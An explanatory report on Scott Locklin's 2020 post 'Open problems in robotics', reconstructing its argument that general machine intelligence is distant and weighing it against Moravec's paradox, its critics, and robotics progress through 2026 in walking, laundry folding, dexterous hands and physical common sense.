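# Scott Locklin's "Open problems in robotics" and the case against near-term general machine intelligence

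## Locklin's post and the argument it makes

"Open problems in robotics" is a blog post by Scott Locklin, a physicist who became a data scientist. It went up on the blog "Locklin on science" on July 29, 2020. Its subject is what robots cannot yet do, and some readers take it as evidence for something larger: that general machine intelligence is far away. General machine intelligence, which most of the field calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. (Some writers add physical tasks to the definition, and the choice matters a good deal to the argument.)

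By 2020, engineers had spent decades on machines that move around and handle things, but nobody could buy a robot that would clear a dinner table. On this reading, if engineers couldn't build that, they were hardly about to build a machine that could do everything a person can. The argument resembles Moravec's paradox, the older observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easier for machines than tasks a small child does, such as picking things up. The post came out more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had talked with a language model.

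### Locklin and his outlook

Locklin finished graduate school in physics and then left the subject to work with data. In *Conditional probability*, Locklin (2026) recalls that his physics courses barely covered the concept (how likely one thing is, given another), but that it became hugely important when he had to estimate how many times people would see an advert. In a December 2025 post warning readers about physics graduate school, he describes funding trouble, consulting to avoid homelessness, and ill health. He had the chance of a career in physics afterwards but didn't want one.

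Much of the blog criticizes things that Locklin thinks people have oversold. He published a post titled *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit* in 2019, and in January 2026 he still called quantum computers "obviously fake". Part of his reason is that he likes a suggestion by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the mysteries of entanglement, the linked behaviour of separated quantum particles, disappear once one thinks in terms of conditional probability, though he says he can't judge whether Jaynes was right. He also writes that entanglement has had one application so far, whose only use has been to pump up fraudulent penny stocks.

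Locklin takes a similar view of AI. In late December 2025 he reviewed *Invention and Innovation* (2023), a book by Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology and energy, about inventions that did harm, such as leaded petrol, inventions that never became dominant as promised, such as airships, and inventions that nobody can get to work, such as fusion reactors. Locklin relays Smil's disapproval of the "AI hypewagon" and his view that continual progress is a myth. Locklin adds that the period when technology really changed how people live has "mostly been over for decades", and that people now get Twitter and longer-lasting phone batteries where earlier generations got refrigeration and gas turbines. It is hard to tell Smil's views from Locklin's in this passage, but Locklin plainly agrees with Smil.

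Locklin judges a technology by what it has changed outside the laboratory. He is also quite willing to believe that a whole field of clever people has fooled itself, and he likes to argue by ridicule. The January post quotes the journalist H. L. Mencken's line that "One horse-laugh is worth ten thousand syllogisms." His doubts about AI in the Smil review rest on the slow pace of technology in general, not on robotics. The argument from robotics is separate, so a reader who finds his general pessimism unpersuasive could still accept it.

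The robotics post opens in the same tone. Locklin remarks that the business press regularly wonders about robots, and that consumer robotics seems to be a "revolutionary trillion dollar market" that is "perpetually 20-years away". The post later got a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

This section reconstructs Locklin's argument without the full text of his post. It uses four problem areas that roboticists commonly distinguish, which may not match Locklin's own list.

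### Four problem areas

In robotics, manipulation means handling objects, which includes grasping, moving, turning and assembling them. To empty a dishwasher full of glasses, a robot has to pick out one glass, choose where to put its fingers, close them, lift without knocking the next glass over, and let go at the right moment above the shelf. If its estimate of the rim's position is off by a centimetre, its fingers go into the glass instead of around it.

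A factory robot avoids most of this because people have arranged the factory around it. The same part arrives at the same spot, facing the same way, thousands of times a day, which doesn't happen in a home. A robotics researcher writing on Robohub, a robotics news site, says household robots are considerably harder to build than industrial robots or smart digital devices, and names physical contact as a major difference from digital devices. Unlike a smart thermostat, a household robot has to carry plates, move chairs and load the washer.

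Locomotion is how a robot moves its body from place to place, on legs or wheels. The household example is carrying a laundry basket downstairs. The basket moves the robot's centre of mass forward and hides the next stair from its cameras. At each step the robot shifts its weight while standing on one foot, and it has to correct any lean before it falls. Wheels make balancing nearly trivial on a flat floor but don't work on stairs.

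Sensing means using measurements from cameras and other instruments to estimate what is around the robot and what it is touching. Cameras provide much of this information, but they work poorly for tactile sensing, the measurement of contact, force and slip at the robot's surface.

Washing up shows why touch matters. Suppose two flat fingers squeeze a glass from opposite sides, each with force N. Friction lets each finger hold up a weight of at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the glass slips unless 2μN is at least its weight, mg. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.6 when the glass is dry, each finger has to press with about 2.5 newtons. Soap lowers μ a lot, and if it falls to 0.2, each finger has to press three times as hard, with about 7.4 newtons. (Both values of μ are illustrative.) The dry glass and the soapy one can look almost the same to a camera.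 A person feels the glass begin to slip and tightens their grip without thinking. A robot without tactile sensing has to guess how hard to squeeze, and it can drop the glass or crack it if it guesses wrong.

Physical common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects behave, for example that a full cup spills when tilted. A robot might have to tidy away a magazine with a half-full mug of tea on it. A person would see at once that pulling the magazine would drag the mug along and spill the tea, so they would lift the mug first, even if they had never seen either object before. A robot without this knowledge could still pull the magazine, even if it identified both objects correctly, knew their positions to the millimetre and had excellent hands.

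Real chores require most of these abilities together, many times over, and the errors add up. Suppose clearing a table means moving twenty objects, and the robot moves each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing without one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per object, the chance is still only about 82%, which means an accident roughly every fifth or sixth dinner, too often for a household robot. Yet it would be easy to film that robot clearing one table perfectly, so a claim that a robot "can clear a table" may not mean that it does so reliably.

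### The argument in numbered steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs:

1. Robots fail at simple physical tasks.
2. They fail because they lack an understanding of the physical world, and not only because their hardware is poor or their training data thin.
3. General intelligence requires that understanding.
4. No known method is close to supplying it.

So general machine intelligence is far away.

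Locklin does not state any of the four premises or the conclusion; this report supplies them. His joke about the market that never arrives suggests premise 1 but doesn't state it, since a product can also fail to arrive because it costs too much.

Premise 1 is an observation, and "simple" in it means simple for people. Specialists were making the same observation at about the time of the post. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021), a paper on embodied intelligence (intelligence exercised through a body that senses and acts in the physical world), describes the robots of the day as brittle when anything unexpected happens and limited to particular tasks in very narrow conditions. It also calls it an "open secret" that the vast majority of autonomous robots in the world rely heavily on human supervision and intervention. This second admission is more useful to the argument because it means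 that a robot can appear to do more by itself than it does, though it applies to the robots of 2021.

Premise 2 is a claim about why robots fail, and it is much bolder. The robot that dropped the glass may have had no sensors in its fingers that could register slip, which would be a hardware problem, or its training may have included very few wet glasses, which would be a data problem. It is also possible that nothing in the robot corresponds to the knowledge that wet things are slippery, in which case it would drop the wet plate and the wet spoon as well. Only this last explanation would support premise 2.

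Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, can test whether the hardware is at fault. If a person using the robot's cameras and fingers can wash the glass, the hardware is good enough and the fault lies in whatever normally controls the robot. Telling whether the robot lacks data or understanding is harder, because more data might produce the understanding. The natural test is to train the robot on wet glasses and then give it a wet object it has never handled. The word "only" in the premise means that hardware and data may be part of the problem, but not all of it.

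Premise 3 extends the argument from robots to intelligence, and its meaning depends on how general intelligence is defined. If the definition includes physical tasks, a machine that cannot clear a table lacks general intelligence whatever the reason for its failure, so the diagnosis in premise 2 hardly matters. If it covers only intellectual tasks, premise 3 makes the substantive claim that a machine could not, say, talk someone through dealing with a burst pipe by telephone, or design a sound experiment, without the same understanding that keeps a person from spilling tea. This version is more interesting because it would count even against a machine with no body.

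Descriptions of the goal do not always make clear which version is meant. In an essay on why people make mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes research on artificial general intelligence as an attempt to distinguish a thinking entity from present-day technology such as machine learning. He says the idea is to build something autonomous. That could be a robot, or a program that acts on a computer network without handling physical objects.

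Premise 4 is a claim about the state of research, so like premise 1 it carries a date. The best support for it around 2020 came from a contrast. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* describes rapid progress over the previous decade in computer vision and language processing, where systems that learned from data had left hand-engineered ones far behind on problems such as face recognition and machine translation. Robotics had derived only some benefit, for instance in machine vision. A sceptic could reasonably say that the most successful method in AI had been around for years and had not produced a robot that copes with an ordinary house. (An optimist could look at the same contrast and say that the method had barely reached robots yet. The contrast by itself doesn't decide between them.)

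Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion follows only if a method nobody has yet will take a long time to find, an assumption people rarely state. "Far away" is also undefined, so someone who means fifty years and someone who means ten can both make the argument without noticing that they disagree.

Different kinds of evidence also bear on different premises. A robot that reliably cleared tables in strangers' houses would count directly against premise 1 and probably against premise 4, but it would not affect premise 3. If a machine did the full range of intellectual work while robots still dropped glasses, that would either count against premise 3, at least in its intellectual version, or show that a machine can have the understanding even if its body fails for other reasons. In either case, bad robots would no longer be a sign that general machine intelligence was distant.

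Some people go further and conclude that because general machine intelligence is far away, there is nothing to fear. Brooks comes close to this when he writes that mistaken predictions about AI lead to fear of things that are not going to happen. The conclusion follows from the numbered argument only if one adds that nothing short of a machine with general intelligence could do serious harm, and none of the four premises covers that. Writing a post about what robots cannot do does not commit Locklin to this conclusion.

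## Moravec's paradox and what it predicts

Roboticists had noticed the contrast between clever programs and clumsy robots long before Locklin wrote about it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the best-known description of it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He said it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or in intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" at seeing and moving around. The logicians Gurevich and Blass (2024) quote the passage at length in *On logic and generative AI*, a dialogue about what chatbots understand.

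In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The pure reasoning programs of the time did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended to die, so large parts of the human brain became very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People don't notice how well they see and move because everybody else does it just as well, and they noticed how badly they reason only when they could compare themselves with computers. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it works only because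 a much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it.

### How much computing a brain needs

If seeing and moving are hard because they take a huge amount of computation, one can ask how much, and when computers will have it. Moravec (1998) tried to answer both questions in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The estimate goes like this:

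1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
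4. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The multiplication is right, but step 3 is shaky. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. That makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large, and the ratio reaches 100,000 only if the retina's volume is about 0.015 cubic centimetres. The answer also depends on the choice to scale by volume. The same paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and make the answer a hundred times smaller. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he scaled by neurons for the 1988 book and got 10 trillion instructions a second, so he must have used a larger ratio then. He switched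 to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much bigger than those in the retina.

He also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions on each position. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case their close match supports the estimate. But nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov could apply, and if the estimate had been ten times lower, a third might have seemed plausible too.

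Even so, the figure has held up reasonably well. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates the brain's processing power from the number of connections between neurons and how often they fire, and gets between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second. Moravec's number is at the bottom of that range. Erdil adds that a single H100, a chip for training and running AI models, has similar raw processing power to a brain.

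### Moravec expected humanlike robots soon

Moravec says robotics programs could use about 500 MIPS in 1998. Going from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, computers would reach that level in about 2016. They would reach it in 2024 at one doubling every 18 months, and in 2033 at one every two years. He predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

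Moravec's 1991 timetable for robots was just as bold. He predicted that robots with the brainpower of a reptile would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Robots that learned from experience would follow in the next decade, then robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation, and by 2040, robots that reasoned. After 2050, their successors could replace people in every essential task.

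Moravec repeatedly moved these dates later. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalls arguing in 1978 that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. He gave twenty years in later versions of the essay and forty in both the 1988 and the 1998 books. In the preface, he admits that useful household robots had not appeared as he had hoped, then adds, "But, this time for sure!"

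Moravec, for whom the paradox is named, thought that humanlike machines were a few decades off. The paradox ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines, but predicting when machines will master them requires a separate assumption about the speed of progress. Moravec assumed that cheap computing would bring the hard skills within reach. That assumption now looks too simple, because a chip with roughly a brain's processing power exists and robots still can't match the dexterity of a toddler, as the roboticist Michael Posa wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025).

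Others have taken the same observation as a reason for caution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people underestimate the difficulty of AI because they are mostly unaware of how complex their own thinking is. One of her examples is charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. She considered it far beyond the AI of 2021.

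### A record, an explanation and a forecast

People use the name "Moravec's paradox" for three claims. The first is that computers reasoned well in some areas before they could see or handle things. The second is that evolution explains why. The third is a forecast that machines will next master what people find hard, and will master last what people find easy. The first claim can be true even if the forecast is useless.

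Chess seems to support all three. By 1991 two desk-sized computers played at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, while robotics offered only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Chess is also a recent invention, as the explanation requires. But a reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that a chess position fits into 32 bytes, whereas no practical amount of data would fully describe a flower. Perhaps computers play chess well because it is small and has fixed rules, and its age is irrelevant.

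Image recognition came after chess, so it fits the record. It fits the evolutionary explanation less well, because seeing is about as old as moving, yet computers got good at recognizing objects years before robots got good at handling them. Anyone using the paradox as a forecast in 2010 would have expected image recognition to stay hard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that AI now matches people on long-standing tests of image recognition and language understanding, and that neither is considered a major challenge any more, though there are questions about how reliable the tests are.

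Ordinary language also fits the forecast poorly. Three-year-olds can talk, so machines should have learned to talk late. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Chatbots then made a lot of progress on social interaction before any robot could be trusted to clear a table. Erdil argues that language is new in evolutionary terms, so we should have expected fluent chatbots before capable robots. His argument is reasonable, but he made it two years after ChatGPT came out.

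A trace of Moravec's pattern remains in language tasks. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models, the newest from late 2025, multiple-choice questions about what other people feel, want, believe and see. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal speech fell between 80% and 95%. On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

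Folding clothes is the best remaining example of the paradox, since most adults do it without thinking and robots have only recently begun to do it. Folding is too new for natural selection to have worked on, but it depends on eyes and fingers, which are very old. A shortage of data could also explain the difficulty. The internet is full of text but contains almost no records of how hard fingers press on a T-shirt. That shortage would have kept folding difficult for robots regardless of how human abilities evolved, and it can end once somebody pays to collect the data.

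### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other.

AI researchers, he says, talk mainly about the tasks that interest them. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and machines, and programmers solve thousands of similar problems without much discussion. Predicting hit songs or stock prices is hard for both, so there is little progress to discuss. If we leave out both groups, the remaining tasks must be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They will therefore suggest that the two kinds of difficulty are opposites, whether or not that is true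 of tasks in general. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that the two are poorly correlated rather than opposite.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks done on a computer, comes fairly close to the plot Narayanan wants, though only for one kind of work. Its makers compared how long each task would take a person with how well five AI models did it. Among tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models. Among tasks under half an hour, the share was 44.4%. Difficulty for people and for AI rose together, which is bad for the law of opposites. However, only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for the models, and the benchmark's makers blame the perceptual and interactive demands of the work, which is a point in Moravec's favour. (They also had little reason to include tasks that every model would pass, so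 Narayanan's complaint about selection may apply here as well.)

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) is much broader, covering over 19,000 tasks from American jobs. But Schaal had language models score the tasks on factors drawn from the paradox and related theories, so we can't use the results to test whether the paradox is true.

Narayanan also finds the evolutionary explanation weak. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks, and such programs failed outside small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or science takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

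Erdil tries to fix the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. He argues that a skill's age alone can't explain why it is hard to automate, because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He adds that the human genome holds far too little information to specify each of the brain's connections, so evolution must have produced a brain that is good at learning, and the learning happens within each lifetime. If so, a machine that learns less efficiently than a brain can compensate with more data. These changes make the explanation more believable, but they also make the barrier look less permanent.

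Narayanan worries that the paradox has misled people in two directions. Because they think reasoning is easy for computers, they see success at chess and fear that machines will soon be superhuman at science or at running a government. He may be too relaxed about this, because AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics since he wrote. His argument partly allows for that, since he suspects that reasoning is limited in part by the lack of quick, accurate feedback, and a computer can check a proof far more easily than a legal argument.

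The other error is to assume that job losses and safety risks from robotics must be far off because robotics is hard. Narayanan replies that people said computer vision was hard too, until deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) transformed it around 2012. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had set a list of household challenges for robots, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do.

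### What working roboticists say

Roboticists who defend the paradox mostly draw on their own work. Eric Jang, who worked on robot learning at Google, wrote in *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020) that it is a consequence of how complex physical reality is, not a true paradox. He filmed himself opening a bag of dates, which took 36 seconds. Going through the video frame by frame, he counted about 14 skills, such as judging how much force the packaging would take and adjusting his grip when it slipped. Google's teams had needed two to three years to build a system that could grasp almost any object. Jang concluded that if each of the other 13 skills took as long, robots with human abilities were "a long, long way" off.

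Taken one after another, 13 skills at two to three years each would take 26 to 39 years, and at the end the robot could open a bag of dates. Jang was making a point about complexity more than offering a schedule, and he doubted that such skills even divide up neatly. The sum also assumes that each skill needs its own project. (He has since become much more optimistic about robots.)

The robotics company Physical Intelligence disputes that assumption in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Its researchers took a model already trained on many kinds of robot movement and adapted it to a series of Holson's challenges, mostly with under nine hours of new data per task. The average success rate was 52%, too low to be reliable, but a comparison model without the earlier robot training never succeeded. The company accepts the evolutionary account of why people find physical work easy,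 but it attributes machines' difficulty to scarce data, since nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan.

This defence is only a partial answer to Narayanan. It gives good reasons why physical tasks have been hard for robots, which he doesn't really deny, but it doesn't establish a general rule about what will be hard for AI. If the difficulty comes from a lack of data, it should shrink as companies collect more.

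### How much this helps premises 2 and 4

Premise 2 was that robots fail because they lack an understanding of the physical world, and not only because of poor hardware or too little data. The paradox gives this premise little support. Moravec blamed a lack of computing power and Physical Intelligence blames a lack of data, both of which premise 2 treats as only partial explanations.

Better evidence comes from systems without bodies, because a bad gripper can't explain their mistakes. In April 2024 Gurevich and Blass asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, how many animals there would be if they put two of one kind and three of another into a closed space and checked a month later. Gemini answered five, although some of the animals might have eaten the others, died or had young. When they tried again in early May, Gemini had improved but still made less dramatic errors of the same sort. A real gap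 in understanding can still close quickly, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a machine could in theory learn physical intuition without a body.

The paradox gives slightly more support to premise 4, that no known method is close to supplying this understanding. It is a fair reason to expect physical skills to arrive late, but we can't infer from it whether the method that will deliver them already exists. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but they didn't have the graphics chips that later made those ideas work on images. For more than twenty years, a sceptic could reasonably have said that no known method was close to giving computers sight.

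## How far the listed problems have been solved

Roboticists published their own lists of unsolved problems at about the time of Locklin's post. In 2018 the journal Science Robotics published ten grand challenges for the field, including better batteries, navigation in extreme environments and AI with common sense. In September 2020 American researchers published a national robotics roadmap that still treated grasping and manipulation as a research problem. By then a few legged robots could walk well outdoors. Robot arms could pick up many kinds of object, but could rarely do much with them afterwards.

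### Walking and running

For decades, engineers kept humanoids upright by controlling the zero-moment point, the spot on the ground where the floor's push cancels the robot's tendency to tip. The robot stays up as long as that spot is under its foot. On a flat floor, if the robot's centre of mass is at height h and accelerates forward at a rate a, the spot moves backward by ha/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor and 12 centimetres in front of its heel starts to tip if it accelerates forward at more than about 1.3 metres per second squared, which is why older humanoids walked cautiously. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks thinks that most companies still start from this method but have added reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

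Engineers usually train a walking policy in simulation, roughly as follows:

1. They build a simulated copy of the robot, with the right masses, joints and motor limits, and run thousands of copies at once.
2. Many times a second, the policy (a neural network) receives each copy's joint angles, tilt and commanded speed, and outputs a target position for every joint.
3. Each copy earns points for moving at the commanded speed and loses points for falling, jerking or wasting energy.
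4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that scored better than expected become more likely.
5. The engineers randomly vary the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and shove it now and then, so that the policy can't rely on any exact value.
6. They copy the finished network onto the real robot, often with no further training.

A robot can fall in a simulator without being damaged, and a policy that has worked on thousands of slightly different simulated robots will usually work on the real one.

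The phone company Honor told Fortune (2026) that its humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports that a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree has walked through snow at −47°C for several hours. Radar Digital's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot catches boxes with AI* reports that another Unitree humanoid, the G1, used its own cameras to catch thrown boxes in 65% of tests, though people did better.

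This progress has not made humanoids safe to live with. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and so eight times the kinetic energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it is walking, a distance that is hard to keep inside a home.

Robots on wheels are further along than robots that handle objects. Driverless taxis and delivery robots already serve paying customers, though people watch the taxis remotely and occasionally step in. Rivière and Denain think navigation is ahead of manipulation because small errors matter less. A robot can usually cross a room safely if it is ten centimetres off, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

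### Learning to fold clothes

In 2010 Pieter Abbeel's group at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot that took about 20 minutes to fold a towel. The group later cut the time to a minute and a half. But the researchers had designed the procedure around towels, starting with finding the corners, so it was little use for a shirt.

Most robots that fold clothes now learn from examples, and many use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how Google built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. Google started with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web. To collect robot data, it bought 13 robots and built three test kitchens. Over 17 months, workers remotely controlled the robots to pick things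 up, open drawers and put things away, more than 130,000 times in all. Each recording paired camera images with the arm movements the worker directed next. Google then trained the model to output those movements when given the images and the instruction.

RT-2 receives a camera image and an instruction, and outputs a string of numbers that give a position for the gripper in three dimensions, the angles to turn it to and how far to open it. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times per task. When the researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it took the can to her photograph. She appeared nowhere in the robot recordings, but the model had learned what she looked like from the web.

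Folding has improved much with this approach. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeed on 95% of T-shirts and shorts, and on 75% of harder items such as jeans. Another company, DYNA Robotics, has used its robots to fold napkins and towels, the easiest kinds of laundry. One robot ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. DYNA's robot also folded over 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check.

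The skill can also carry over to a different robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded no folding on them. The Decoder gives the success rate as 80%. Experienced human operators who tried the same arms for the first time did about equally well. The robot's failures there are therefore weak evidence that it lacks some understanding that people have, since people working through the same arms failed about as often. (The operators would presumably have improved with practice.)

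### Holson's household Olympics

Folding may be a misleadingly easy example because it suits current robots. Benjie Holson points out in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) that a robot can fold a towel without pushing hard, and needs only to open and close its hands. It can see whether it is holding the cloth, so it doesn't need a sense of touch, and it can be off by one to three centimetres. Many other chores, such as turning a key, require much more.

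Holson therefore proposed 15 events in five categories: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. A robot had to complete each event by itself, take no more than ten times as long as Holson did, and be filmed in a single unedited video at normal speed. He thought the hardest laundry event, hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, was three to ten years away.

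Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 events within months. The company says these included the top event in three categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It could not complete the dress shirt event because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. In April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, peeled oranges without a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also beat Physical Intelligence's times for using a key and turning a sock inside out.

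A competition video needs only one success, though, and Physical Intelligence's robots completed these tasks only about half the time. The company also made the key event easier by letting the robot pick the key up from a table. Holson had wanted the keyring dropped into the robot's hand, so that it would have to sort out the keys there. Even so, an expert had chosen these tasks a year earlier because robots couldn't do them.

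### Hands and touch

Five-fingered hands still perform much worse than simple grippers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model, introduced by Google DeepMind in July 2026, that controls a whole humanoid, including its fingers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's success rates. With one five-fingered hand, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It succeeded with a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and tied a bin bag in 44%. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a robot with a two-fingered gripper reached 89.6% on precise insertion, which suggests that screwing in a bulb is harder because the hand has to keep the bulb aligned while it turns.

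Brooks predicted this sort of trouble in September 2025. Figure and Tesla, two American companies that build humanoid robots, had said they would train the robots largely on video of people doing tasks. He argues that video leaves out touch, which matters most. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and a camera records none of their signals. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, partly because people had spent decades finding good ways to record and transmit them, which nobody has done for touch.

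Brooks's most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, but she did light one, on what seems to have been her first try with numb fingers. The experiment shows that touch makes people much quicker and surer, but not that a robot needs it. Brooks gives a better example in his replies to readers, which is finding something by feel in a bag you can't see into, a task that more video won't help with.

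The best reply to Brooks is how much robots have since done without a sense of touch. Holson listed the lack of touch as a main limit of current robots, yet a robot with simple grippers completed most of his events within months. Physical Intelligence has also reported that robot models get better at learning from videos of people as the models grow. Neither result quite refutes Brooks, because the company used recordings from robots as well as video, and its grippers fall far short of the human dexterity that humanoid makers promise.

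Brooks also wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That forecast already looks doubtful. Rivière and Denain report that CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and claims human speed and 99% reliability. If those robots are profitable, Brooks was wrong by about a decade. His fifteen-year forecast is safer. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids by then, but many will have wheels, grippers and perhaps three arms.

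There has been much less progress on touch itself. Researchers at MIT have built a device that holds a robot hand alongside a person's own, so that the person can guide it and feel some of the forces on its joints while the robot hand's sensors record contact. Brooks thinks this is a step in the right direction but a long way from capturing what a person feels. Most recent progress in manipulation has come from working around the lack of touch, and a robot that relies on vision alone still has difficulty handling a soapy glass.

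### Knowing what will happen

Physical common sense is harder to measure because a robot can succeed by copying what it saw in training, so a fairer test uses something unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence asked its π0.7 model to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. In the training data, the researchers found only two of their own recordings that involved air fryers, both of a robot closing one, along with some data from an outside collection. Given only the instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and after the company trained it on that coaching, it could do the task alone. A person who had never seen an air fryer might also want some coaching, though probably less.

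In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), although it is a general-purpose model that nobody sells as a robot controller. Its predecessor had managed 19.6% two months earlier. Astra picked up bread with tongs 90% of the time, up from 10%, and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

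Some of the tasks test little besides physical common sense. In one, the robot has to pull a towel to bring the distant soft toy on top of it within reach. The toy moves with the towel, just as the mug moves with the magazine. In another, the robot has to tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on both.

It did all this without touch. It took about ten seconds to decide on each set of movements, and the arms could not adjust during that time, so it could hardly catch a slipping glass. Its overall score of 41.2% means that it failed more often than it succeeded. Other language models have done far worse on other tests. When the AI company Anthropic had models control robot arms directly, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks.

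Everyday variety also remains a problem. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that companies rarely showed their robots coping with new objects or places. Physical Intelligence's robots had cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes, but nobody had tested what happened when food had dried onto the plates or the dishwasher was nearly full. No robot had assembled flat-pack furniture by itself or made a pasta dish.

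### Demonstrations and dependable robots

The table-clearing robot that got each of its 20 steps right 95% of the time had a 36% chance of getting them all right in one run. At 99.9% per step, its chance would be about 98%, which is closer to what a household needs.

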